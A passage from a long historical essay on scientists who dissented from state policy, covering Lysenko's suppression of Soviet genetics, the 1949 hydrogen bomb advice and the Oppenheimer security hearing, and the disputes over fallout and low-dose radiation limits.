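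About 700 people attended that meeting, a session of the Agricultural Academy held from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Lysenko had kept the preparations secret, so most of his critics were absent, and only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, Joseph Rapoport, said that biologists were close to understanding what genes are. In closing, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had read and approved his report. From then on, anyone who disputed his biology was defying the party. Seven of the eight recanted, some of them immediately. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

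Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors. Vladimir Strunnikov, who later headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, put the number of people dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts at several thousand. Officials had textbooks and mutant strains destroyed. Some breeders kept working by pretending to follow Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but told the session that he owed it to Lysenko's school.

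The geneticists opposed state policy, but their views matched those of most of the world's specialists. Lysenko rejected that scientific consensus with the state's backing. The geneticists were right on the evidence of the time, and the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 bore out Rapoport's forecast within five years.

### The physics conference that never met

Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, was a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, which ranked above the Agricultural Academy. After the August session he publicly endorsed Lysenko's biology, but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". In November 1948 he and the minister of higher education proposed a national physics conference on physicists' failure to criticise "idealism", the doctrine that objects do not exist independently of the mind. Soviet critics had long accused relativity and quantum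 mechanics of idealism. The organisers printed invitations for 600 participants and set the opening for 21 March 1949, but the conference never took place.

The usual explanation is that Stalin spared physics because he needed the bomb. *Stalin and the Bomb*, a 1995 review in The American Spectator of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, repeats one version, in which Stalin called off the conference and told his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to "leave them in peace". In another version, Beria suggested to Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, that the suspect theories be purged. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them, and Beria told Stalin. This secondhand account comes from a passage that Ludwik Kowalski posted to a mailing list, in which the physicist E. Kruglyakov recalls hearing the story from Kurchatov's deputy.

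Kojevnikov searched the party and academy archives and found no document to support the story. He gives three reasons to doubt it:

- Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics.
- Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb, so his own position was insecure.
- The Central Committee's Secretariat postponed the conference on 9 April, after its propaganda chief said that the organisers had not prepared it properly. Nothing shows that Stalin or Beria took part.

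The second reason is weak, because the state had the most to lose from disrupting the project just before the first test, in August 1949. The third is stronger, although a spoken order from Stalin might have left no trace. Kojevnikov credits the physicists' skill or luck in bureaucratic politics, and argues that the conference would not have banned any theory. Professors at Moscow University resented the power of the Academy's physicists and used the three months of preparatory meetings to accuse them of idealism and servility to the West.

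Vizgin (1999) takes the opposite view in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, arguing that physicists used the bomb project effectively as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s and that this saved physics from the fate of biology. According to Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, no document explains why the conference was cancelled.

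The history of other subjects suggests that a science could survive ideological campaigns without being needed for the bomb. Pechenkin finds that these campaigns did little lasting damage to research in chemistry either. Astronomy had much less to offer a weapons programme, yet *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) reports that it had "no purges and no Lysenko" after the war. In linguistics, Stalin intervened in 1950 on the side of the traditional, internationally accepted theory. Biology may therefore have been the exception, and its link to the food supply is a plausible explanation.

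The bomb probably gave physicists some protection. Kojevnikov notes that the critics in the preparatory meetings attacked several eminent physicists, most of them Jewish, but spared people who worked on the bomb. Cosmologists had no such protection, according to *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025), and critics attacked their theories for thirty years. Even prominent physicists were not fully protected. *Cosmology* (2026) reproduces a memorandum of January 1956 in which party officials complained of serious ideological errors at an Academy session on relativity. The officials' targets included Lev Landau and Vitaly Ginzburg, who both later won Nobel Prizes.

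### The letter of three hundred

A few months earlier, Landau and Ginzburg had signed a much bolder document. On 11 October 1955 scientists sent the party leadership a 21-page letter asking it to end Lysenko's control of biology. More than 300 people eventually signed, including Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, who held leading posts in the nuclear programme, and Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb.

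Nikita Khrushchev, who led the party after Stalin's death, liked Lysenko and reportedly called the letter "outrageous", according to *Letter of Three Hundred*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Even so, Lysenko resigned as president of the Agricultural Academy in 1956, and physics institutes began to open genetics laboratories. But he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser and regained the presidency for a time in 1961. He lost his institute only in 1965, after the party removed Khrushchev.

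The physicists deserve only part of the credit. Three biologists wrote the letter and collected the signatures, and biologists had been sending letters for years without result. *Beneath any criticism*, a study of a later dispute over Lysenko, notes that biologists had begun to fight back in the botanical journals before Stalin died. Khrushchev had also relaxed censorship and repression, which made a collective protest much less dangerous than it would have been in 1948. The physicists' names probably made the protest harder to dismiss, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the change of ruler.

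The nuclear programme also helped genetics by giving the state a practical use for the science it had banned. Ichikawa's *Against Lysenkoites' Hegemony* (2012) uses the minutes of the Academy of Sciences to trace how biology returned to the Academy's agenda because the growth of nuclear work had made the effects of radiation on living things an important research topic.

### Protection without influence

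The contrast suggests that a field's national importance can protect scientists whom the state cannot replace, but endanger those whose findings threaten the programme. Both crop science and nuclear physics mattered to Stalin. Genetics implied that Lysenko's promises to him were false, whereas relativity did not contradict any promise about the bomb. Stalin also thought he could replace the geneticists. This was easier to believe of plant breeders than of bomb designers, because a poor harvest can be blamed on the weather or on saboteurs, while a bomb that fails to explode is much harder to excuse.

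Physicists had this protection even when the leadership distrusted them. In his notes of a meeting with Stalin and Beria, Kurchatov (1946) recorded misgivings about whether Sergei Vavilov, Pyotr Kapitsa and two other leading physicists were working for the good of the country. Later that year Kapitsa lost the directorship of his institute after clashing with Beria over how to run the bomb project, but he was neither imprisoned nor executed. Secret police agents also reported on Landau's conversations. A KGB file published by the Bukovsky Archive as *19 December 1957 (KGB) Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) records his "slanderous remarks" about party leaders in 1953, but he was still free to sign the letter against Lysenko in 1955.

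This protection did not give physicists a say over the weapons. In March 1954, after the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test, Kurchatov and three colleagues wrote that humanity faced the end of all life on Earth. *Condensates in Quantum Chromodynamics*, a physics paper written for the centenary of Kurchatov's birth, reports that the leadership still held that a world war would destroy capitalism. Kurchatov was the country's most indispensable scientist and was not punished for the warning, but it did not change policy. Physicists had more success when they defended genetics, perhaps because this required the state to give up Lysenko rather than its weapons.

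### How far the case applies to democracies

*Anti-science kills* presents Lysenko's rise as a lesson for the United States, where it describes growing attacks on biomedical research. The most extreme parts of the story do not apply there, because no American official could have had 12 members of a scientific academy shot, or settled a question about heredity by announcing that the ruling party had approved the answer. A democratic government can promote a minority view that suits its policy, as the US government did with its 2025 panel of climate sceptics, but other scientists can still publish their objections, sue, or find another employer. The American atomic scientists of 1946 took their case to Congress and the press, whereas the letter of three hundred went privately to the party leadership, and no Soviet newspaper printed it until 1989.

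The incentives that helped Lysenko can also arise in democracies. Any government in a hurry may prefer the adviser who promises the earliest result and see a request for more testing as obstruction. Free publication makes such a mistake less likely to last. Lysenko's doctrine survived for three decades largely because his critics could not safely report its failures.

A democracy may also protect experts only while it needs them. During the war, Groves cleared scientists despite his doubts about them, but he later turned against them.

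## The hydrogen bomb and the Oppenheimer hearing, 1949 to 1954

Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and after the war he became the government's leading adviser on atomic weapons. In October 1949 he chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled it three months later. In June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing on charges that included his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The committee's advice failed for different reasons from those that led to the loss of his clearance, though many people tell this as the story of a scientist whom the state punished for being right.

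### What the committee advised

After the first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, some American scientists and officials began to press for the "Super", a bomb that would get most of its power from fusing hydrogen nuclei rather than from splitting uranium or plutonium, as an atomic bomb does. Edward Teller had pursued the idea since 1942. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to pursue it, and eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

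The committee considered a design in which an atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap but hard to ignite, so the designers expected to need tritium, a scarcer form that burns more easily. Only a full test could show whether a given model worked. Still, the committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

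Its members objected mainly to the weapon's explosive power. Once ignition succeeded, engineers could keep adding deuterium, and only the means of delivery would limit the size of the explosion. The committee expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and to cause damage over hundreds of square miles. A smaller version would offer no saving over an atomic bomb, so the Super made sense only against very large targets, which in practice meant cities.

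All eight hoped to avoid developing the weapon and agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment". They still supported other work on nuclear weapons, and in the same report they asked for studies of how to produce more fissionable material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and support for the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel to raise its yield.

The committee members disagreed about what the United States should promise. James Conant drafted an annex for the six-man majority, which included Oppenheimer. The majority believed that a super bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did. They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its stock of atomic bombs.

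Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex. They condemned the weapon more harshly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect another country's preparations once those reached the testing stage, even without inspectors.

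Few of these men had held a consistent view. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Oppenheimer and Fermi both favoured the Super during the war, turned against it on moral grounds in late 1945, and supported work on it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949. Galison and Bernstein think historians created the false picture of two fixed camps by relying too heavily on the transcript of the 1954 hearing.

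### Truman's decision

The five commissioners split three to two in their November memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (Lilienthal, 1949). The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues recommended against the Super. Lilienthal thought it could not do significantly more damage to the Soviet Union than atomic bombs already could. Henry Smyth, a physicist, added that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it.

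Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international control, and to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean wrote that renouncing the bomb in public would grant the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly". The president therefore received the objection intact, along with a reasoned reply. The Chicago scientists' objections in 1945 never reached the president this way, because they went through the scientists' own managers on the Scientific Panel.

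The Joint Chiefs of Staff took Dean's side. According to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, they were sure that the Soviets would pursue the weapon and feared that American restraint would look like weakness. They also complained to the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, that the scientists were exceeding their jurisdiction by suggesting strategy. They had a point, since physicists have no special knowledge of how foreign governments will react to a weapon. Smyth admitted this in his statement to Truman. But the commission's chairman, a lawyer, had reached the same conclusion as the scientists.

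Truman asked Lilienthal, Johnson and the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to advise him. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent the chiefs' recommendation straight to the president, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Truman had made up his mind before the three men came to see him on 31 January 1950. He asked them, "What the hell are we waiting for?", and the meeting lasted seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing.

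The final meeting was short, but that is weak evidence that Truman's mind was closed, because he had had the commission's memorandum since November. Still, he seems never to have been in much doubt, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, although he complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it. Senator Brien McMahon, who had sponsored civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, was also pressing him for a crash programme. The committee was heard, but it probably had little chance of persuading him.

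It also failed to get the public discussion it had asked for. Its members wanted Truman to explain how destructive the weapon would be, but in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950), he announced only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one. His letter to Lilienthal that day, in *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), restricted further official statements. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

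On 31 January Truman had also ordered a review of American aims in peace and war. The paper proposing the review, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether even a feasibility programme would prejudge the larger decisions. By March, before the review was finished, Truman had committed the country to a full programme.

### The new design of 1951

The scientists' technical doubts were still reasonable in 1950. In August, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950), it remained impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or worth the money. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, which draws on Soviet archives, recounts that Soviet physicists spent years on a similar design, the "Tube", and eventually proved it could not work.

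In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with another design. It put the atomic bomb and the fusion fuel in one heavy case as separate units, so that radiation from the bomb would compress the fuel before it burned. Compressed fuel burns far more readily. On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device of this type, code-named Mike, with a force of about ten megatons, several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

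Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project. He told the 1954 hearing that he could hardly imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if those who wrote it had known then what they knew by early 1951. He said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

This makes it hard to read the report as a purely moral stand. If a weapon's unlimited power makes it a danger to humanity, a workable design makes the danger worse. Technical doubts may have influenced Oppenheimer more in 1949 than the annex he signed suggests. He may also have reasoned that the Soviets could find the same design, in which case the argument about an arms race had partly persuaded him.

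### Testing the race argument

Teller gave Fermi a short version of the race argument in October 1945. If the hydrogen bomb was possible, he wrote, it was "out of our powers to prevent it". To justify the decision of 1950, the argument needs four premises:

1. The Soviet Union would build the bomb whatever the United States did.
2. A Soviet lead would be dangerous despite the American stock of atomic bombs.
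3. The United States could not safely wait for evidence of a Soviet bomb before starting its own programme.
4. Racing would do less harm than falling behind.

Soviet records largely support the first premise. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* dates the government's order to investigate a hydrogen bomb to June 1948, more than a year and a half before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov joined the work that month and soon proposed the "Layer Cake", a bomb with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as "a clever feint" or as foolishness. He knew the programme from the inside, but he was a junior physicist in 1950 and was guessing at what Stalin would have thought.

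The same records show that Soviet leaders kept reacting to American moves. They gave the 1948 order after the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied documents on American theoretical work, which they took as evidence of possible major advances. Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's police chief, then made no new administrative decisions on the hydrogen bomb until 31 January 1950, the day Truman announced his own decision. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing how to push the work forward, and on 26 February the government ordered a one-megaton bomb.

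After the Mike test, Beria told the Soviet scientists to "marshal every effort". News of another American test, in March 1954, convinced them that an effective high-yield design existed, and by the end of April they had found the radiation principle for themselves. American restraint would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it might well have slowed it.

The second premise was never directly tested, because the Soviet Union never took the lead. Its first thermonuclear device, a Layer Cake, exploded in August 1953 with a yield of about 400 kilotons. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that fusion supplied at most a fifth of the energy and that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. Unlike Mike, though, it was small enough for an aircraft to carry.

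The Soviets first tested the radiation design in November 1955, so the gap between comparable weapons was three years, as *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) points out, not the ten months writers often give. The United States won no obvious concessions from Moscow with its lead. That is some evidence that a lead over a country with atomic bombs is worth less than Dean feared, although Stalin might have used such a lead differently.

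Herbert York, a physicist who directed the weapons laboratory that Teller had lobbied for, examined the third premise in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York). He supposed that the United States had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb while the Soviets tested on the dates they actually did. The Soviet test of August 1953 would then have prompted a large American programme. If that programme had followed the timetable of the real one, it would have produced an explosion like Mike in April 1956, about five months after the Soviets tested the radiation design. During those months, the United States would still have had a large atomic stockpile and a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons.

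York treats this as the worst plausible outcome. Goncharov's account suggests York's scenario may be too pessimistic, because Soviet physicists would have had no American hydrogen tests to spur them on. On the other hand, York assumes Americans starting three years later would have had the crucial idea just as quickly. Nobody in 1950 could have known that the first Soviet device would be relatively weak, or that its fallout would reveal so much.

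This makes Fermi and Rabi's proposal look more practical. Designers could not trust a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and American scientists detected and analysed both the 1949 and the 1953 Soviet tests, so they could have checked without inspectors whether the Soviet Union was keeping a pledge not to test. Truman never proposed such a pledge, so nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted it.

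On the fourth premise, the commissioners had all agreed that rival programmes would intensify the arms race "in a new way", and by the end of 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested megaton bombs. The two countries have not fought a nuclear war. Supporters of the bomb can attribute this to deterrence, and opponents can attribute it to luck.

York thought the committee had been basically correct, which seems fair on whether the United States could safely wait. However, the majority had called it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce the weapon within a decade, and it took them about six years. Supporters of the bomb predicted Soviet actions better, but exaggerated the danger of letting the Soviets move first.

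### The hearing

By 1953 Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee and was a part-time consultant whose contract and clearance ran until 30 June 1954. In November 1953 William Borden, a former senior aide to Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut Oppenheimer off from secret information.

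Kenneth Nichols signed the letter of charges. He now managed the commission's staff, and as Groves's deputy in 1945 he had forwarded the Szilard petition. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends, relatives and donations, and his answers to security officers during the war. The last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, continued to oppose it after Truman's decision, and discouraged other scientists from working on it. Oppenheimer could have resigned quietly, but he asked for a hearing.

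A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a university president, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gray called it an inquiry, but Roger Robb, the commission's lawyer, conducted it like a prosecution. The board spent a week reading FBI files before the hearing began. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no security clearance, so he could not see those files and had to leave the room when testimony touched on classified information. The FBI also tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers.

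Robb used the 1949 advice to attack Oppenheimer's honesty. Oppenheimer had told the board that the committee did not mean its opposition to be permanent. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Robb then read from the majority's annex that a super bomb "should never be produced", and Oppenheimer agreed that the annex "opposed the program". Robb also challenged his claim of a "surprising unanimity" with a letter from Glenn Seaborg, the absent ninth member, who had reluctantly leaned towards going ahead. Oppenheimer's account was inconsistent, but advisers who expect a prosecutor to search their confidential advice years later have good reason to give less of it.

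On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, with Ward Evans, a chemist, dissenting. Gray and Thomas Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but they called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and faulted him for not supporting the programme enthusiastically.

The commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer on 29 June, the day before his clearance would have lapsed. The majority cited his associations and "fundamental defects" in his character, and said it attached no importance to his opinions in the 1949 debate. Only two of the five commissioners, Strauss and Smyth, had taken part in the 1949 decision. Strauss, who had been ready to build the Super, voted against Oppenheimer, and Smyth, who had opposed building it, cast the only vote for him.

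The commission could simply have stopped asking for Oppenheimer's advice, as Rabi pointed out in testimony reprinted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". The timing suggests that Strauss and his allies wanted a public verdict as well as an end to Oppenheimer's access.

### The case against Oppenheimer

Even so, the commission had grounds for concern. In early 1943 Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley, told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused to take part but did not report the approach for months. When he did, he told security officers that an unnamed intermediary had approached three people on the project. He named Chevalier that December, when Groves ordered him to. In 1954 he admitted that the story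 of three approaches was false and said he had told it "because I was an idiot."

A government may reasonably deny secrets to someone who has misled its officers about attempted espionage. Groves, who had cleared Oppenheimer during the war, testified that he would not clear him under the law as it stood in 1954. The commission also cited other false or evasive statements and Oppenheimer's continuing friendship with Chevalier.

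But the commission had known most of this in 1947, when its members, including Strauss, cleared him. Eisenhower had since tightened the security standard and ordered agencies to re-examine old cases, which may explain part of the change. Oppenheimer had also made enemies by opposing the hydrogen bomb, and by 1953 Strauss was one of the most powerful of them.

Oppenheimer lost his clearance because he had both opposed the hydrogen bomb and had Communist associations, and because officials who wanted him gone were by then in charge. Conant, who drafted the majority annex, and Rabi, who signed the harsher one, also opposed the bomb, but they had no such associations and kept their clearances. In 1947, Oppenheimer had kept his own clearance despite his past. Dean, who had argued for the bomb in 1949, still vouched for him at the hearing as "a man of complete integrity".

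The loyalty test therefore helps explain what happened in 1954, but not why Truman overruled the committee's advice in 1950, which he could do without questioning anyone's allegiance.

### The reversal of 2022

In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. Her department had inherited the commission's records and weapons work. She faulted the process, which had broken the commission's own rules. According to *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, U.S. says* (2022), she concluded that the commission's political leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". Her order also cited a commission lawyer who concluded years later, after an internal review, that "the system failed".

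Granholm's finding about motive fits the timing and conduct of the hearing, but the story Oppenheimer told in 1943 was still false. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Oppenheimer's security clearance* goes too far in describing the ruling as based on his progressive associations and opposition to the hydrogen bomb. It leaves out his falsehoods, and the commissioners had formally denied relying on his opposition to the bomb.

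### Whether the hearing silenced other advisers

The hearing ended Oppenheimer's work as a government adviser, but it is much less clear that it silenced anyone else. Other advisers openly defended him during the proceedings. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American war research, told the board that if it wanted to try a man for expressing strong opinions, it could try Bush himself. Scientists at Los Alamos protested the verdict, and many physicists shunned Teller for testifying that he would prefer to see the country's interests in hands he trusted more than Oppenheimer's.

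The official advisory system also kept working. The General Advisory Committee (1954) met on 3 and 4 November 1954, four months after the verdict, to discuss Soviet tests and reactors. In undated committee minutes, Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman, recommended research on better chemical explosives to Strauss and his colleagues. These records show that Rabi could still advise the commission after signing the harsher 1949 annex. They are weaker evidence about dissent, because a committee can keep giving technical advice while its members avoid asking whether the country should build a weapon at all.

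Some advisers may have suffered for their views before the hearing. Galison and Bernstein report that, by some accounts, Conant's opposition to the hydrogen bomb kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences. If so, other scientists were responsible, since the academy's members elect its president. Younger scientists with left-wing pasts had more to fear than Bush or Rabi, and were less likely to leave a record of what they decided not to say. The prominent advisers, at least, did not stay silent. By 1958 Bethe was arguing inside the government for a ban on nuclear tests.

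## Fallout and radiation limits, 1954 to 2026

Bethe wanted to stop nuclear tests, which spread radioactive debris, or fallout, around the world. On 1 March 1954, six weeks before the Oppenheimer hearing, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with about two and a half times its predicted force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crewman died that September. Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss told reporters that the boat must have been well inside the danger zone, but it had been outside.

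Most people received far smaller doses, and scientists spent the next decade arguing about whether these did any harm. From 1969 they had the same argument about nuclear power stations. The dissenters had more success than they had over the hydrogen bomb, winning a treaty in 1963 and much stricter rules in the 1970s, but several of them suffered for speaking out.

### An agency that promoted and judged

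*Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history of nuclear regulation, traces much of the trouble to a 1954 law that required the commission both to promote and to regulate nuclear power. The commission also made and tested nuclear weapons, and it devoted most of its money and attention to weapons and promotion. Evidence that small doses of radiation were dangerous would have been an argument against all of this work.

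The commission also paid for much of the research that could settle the question. In 1969 it employed about 7,200 people, and its contractors, who ran the national laboratories and weapons plants, employed about 125,000. Many scientists who studied radiation and health therefore depended on the commission for funding. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the commission in Congress, and by the late 1960s it defended nuclear power more fiercely than the commission did.

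### Dose and the linear no-threshold assumption

A dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each gram of tissue. The older American unit is the rad, and the rem adjusts it for the damage each kind of radiation does. For X-rays and gamma rays, one rad is about one rem. A person receives more than 100 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year from natural sources.

Records of atomic bomb survivors show that cancer rises roughly in proportion to dose, down to about 10 rads. Below that, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, any effect is hard to see, because about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. Regulators fill the gap with the linear no-threshold assumption, by which risk goes on falling in proportion to dose and reaches zero only when the dose does. No dose is then completely safe, and anyone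 can estimate the harm with one multiplication:

extra cases = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

A dose too small to worry any one person can therefore cause many cancers if enough people receive it. Nobody can identify the victims, because their cancers look like any others. Critics of the assumption reply that cells repair small amounts of damage, so the risk from a tiny dose may be lower than the straight line implies, or zero.

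In the 1950s and 1960s the commission generally accepted that small doses carried some risk, but argued that the risk was very small and that the benefits outweighed it. Much of the dispute over fallout was therefore about whether to report the danger as a tiny risk to each person or as a number of deaths.

### Pauling, Sakharov and the baby teeth

Linus Pauling, who won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, preferred to describe the harm from fallout as a number of deaths. In 1957 he and two colleagues in St. Louis drafted an appeal to end nuclear testing, and in January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen, gave the United Nations a version signed by more than 9,000 scientists from many countries.

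Not all of Pauling's political trouble came from the petition, since the State Department had already refused him a passport in 1952. But in 1958 he gave up the chairmanship of his division at the California Institute of Technology under pressure over his campaigning. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee on internal security subjected the public health petition to a loyalty test, treating it as a possible Communist operation and demanding the names of the people who had helped to collect signatures. Pauling refused, risking prison for contempt, and the senators backed down.

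In the Soviet Union, a designer of the hydrogen bomb was making a similar calculation. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated how many people a one-megaton explosion in the atmosphere would eventually harm:

1. The explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons. Nitrogen in the air captures them and turns into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that enters every living thing and takes more than 5,000 years to lose half its radioactivity.
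2. As it decays, the carbon gives human tissue a total dose of 0.00075 roentgen (here much the same as a rad), spread over some 8,000 years.
3. Sakharov expected a future population of 30 billion and about three serious cases of cancer, hereditary disease or other harm for every 10,000 people exposed to one roentgen. Multiplying the three figures gives about 6,600 victims.
4. Radioactive strontium and caesium add roughly half as many again, for a total of about 10,000.

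Sakharov estimated that the 50 megatons he thought countries had already tested would harm about 500,000 people. Defenders of testing pointed out that cosmic rays gave people a larger dose than fallout did. He answered that the two world wars had added less than 10 per cent to the century's death rate, and nobody thought this made war normal.

The physicist Frank von Hippel checked the figures when an American journal reprinted Sakharov's paper in 1990. He found the dose somewhat too high and the risk per unit of dose somewhat too low. The errors roughly cancelled, so the total was close to a modern estimate. That total still depends on the linear assumption, because almost all of the harm comes from doses far too small to study directly.

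This was the first time Sakharov had publicly expressed concern about his weapons work, as von Hippel notes in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (2022). His dissent suited the government in 1958, because Khrushchev had announced a halt to Soviet tests that March. When the government resumed testing, Sakharov took his objections to Khrushchev, who told him that scientists should design the weapons and leave their use to political leaders. The Soviet Union then tested a 58-megaton bomb in 1961, which by Sakharov's figures would harm more than half a million people.

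After Pauling and Sakharov had calculated the expected effects of fallout, a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis set out to measure how much of it had reached children. Strontium-90, one of the main products of a nuclear explosion, behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in growing bones and teeth. The commission had been measuring it in human bone since 1953, at first in secret. In December 1958 the St. Louis group, working with local dental schools, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth. Louise Reiss, the physician in charge, published the first results in *Science* in 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the early 1950s. The survey eventually collected about 300,000 teeth. Teeth from children born in 1963 held around 50 times as much strontium-90 as teeth from those born in 1950.

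The teeth showed exposure rather than illness, but the survey provided the public with figures that the commission had not produced and could not classify.

### Why the test ban counts as a success

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three never tested in the atmosphere again, although France and China continued for years. The treaty gave fallout campaigners the ban they had sought on health grounds, making it one of the clearest successes for dissenting scientists since 1945.

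President Kennedy also adopted Pauling and Sakharov's reasoning. When he presented the treaty on television, he conceded that the number of children who would get cancer from fallout might seem statistically small, but said that "it is not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force.

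Both governments had other reasons to sign. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them, and they had just finished long series of tests. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Like the atomic scientists' success in 1946, the treaty required nobody to give up a weapon. It did much more for those who wanted to end fallout than for those who had hoped a ban would end the arms race.

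### Gofman and Tamplin's estimate

In 1963 the commission set up a programme at its Livermore weapons laboratory in California to study what fallout and other releases did to people. It recruited John Gofman, a chemist and physician who had studied under Glenn Seaborg, by then the commission's chairman. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led one of the programme's groups.

Their quarrel with the commission began with a mistaken claim by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, who announced in 1968 that fallout had killed 375,000 American infants. Infant mortality had fallen quickly from 1935 to 1950 and then more slowly, and he blamed fallout for the whole difference. Critics answered that antibiotics and other medical advances had caused the earlier rapid fall, which could not continue forever. Patricia Lindop and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left the Manhattan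 Project in 1944, extended his trend backwards and found it implied that less than a century earlier every American baby would have died. Walker notes that such critics had no reason to protect the commission, and that some worried about what would happen to safety rules once people discovered that Sternglass was wrong.

In April 1969, Tamplin also rejected Sternglass's figure as at least a hundred times too high. But his own estimate still allowed for as many as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths from fallout. John Totter, the commission's head of biology and medicine, liked the criticism of Sternglass but thought Tamplin's own numbers were wrong, and urged him to send them separately to a technical journal. Tamplin refused and published the criticism and his estimate together in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

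That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal guidelines allowed an average dose to the population of 0.17 rad, or 170 millirem, a year. They calculated that if every American received this much, the country would have 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000, which Walker gives as cases and which Gofman and Tamplin went on to describe as deaths. One can reproduce it from round numbers:

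1. A person who receives 0.17 rad a year accumulates about 5 rads by the age of thirty.
2. Each rad raises the rate of cancer by about 2 per cent, so 5 rads raise it by about 10 per cent.
3. Cancer killed about 320,000 Americans a year at the time.
4. Ten per cent of 320,000 is 32,000.

The first figure was lower mainly because it was based on about half as much risk per rad. Both versions were extrapolated in a straight line from risks measured at high doses down to lower ones. The two men first asked for a tenfold cut in the permitted dose and later wanted it reduced to zero.

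### "A fictitious dose"

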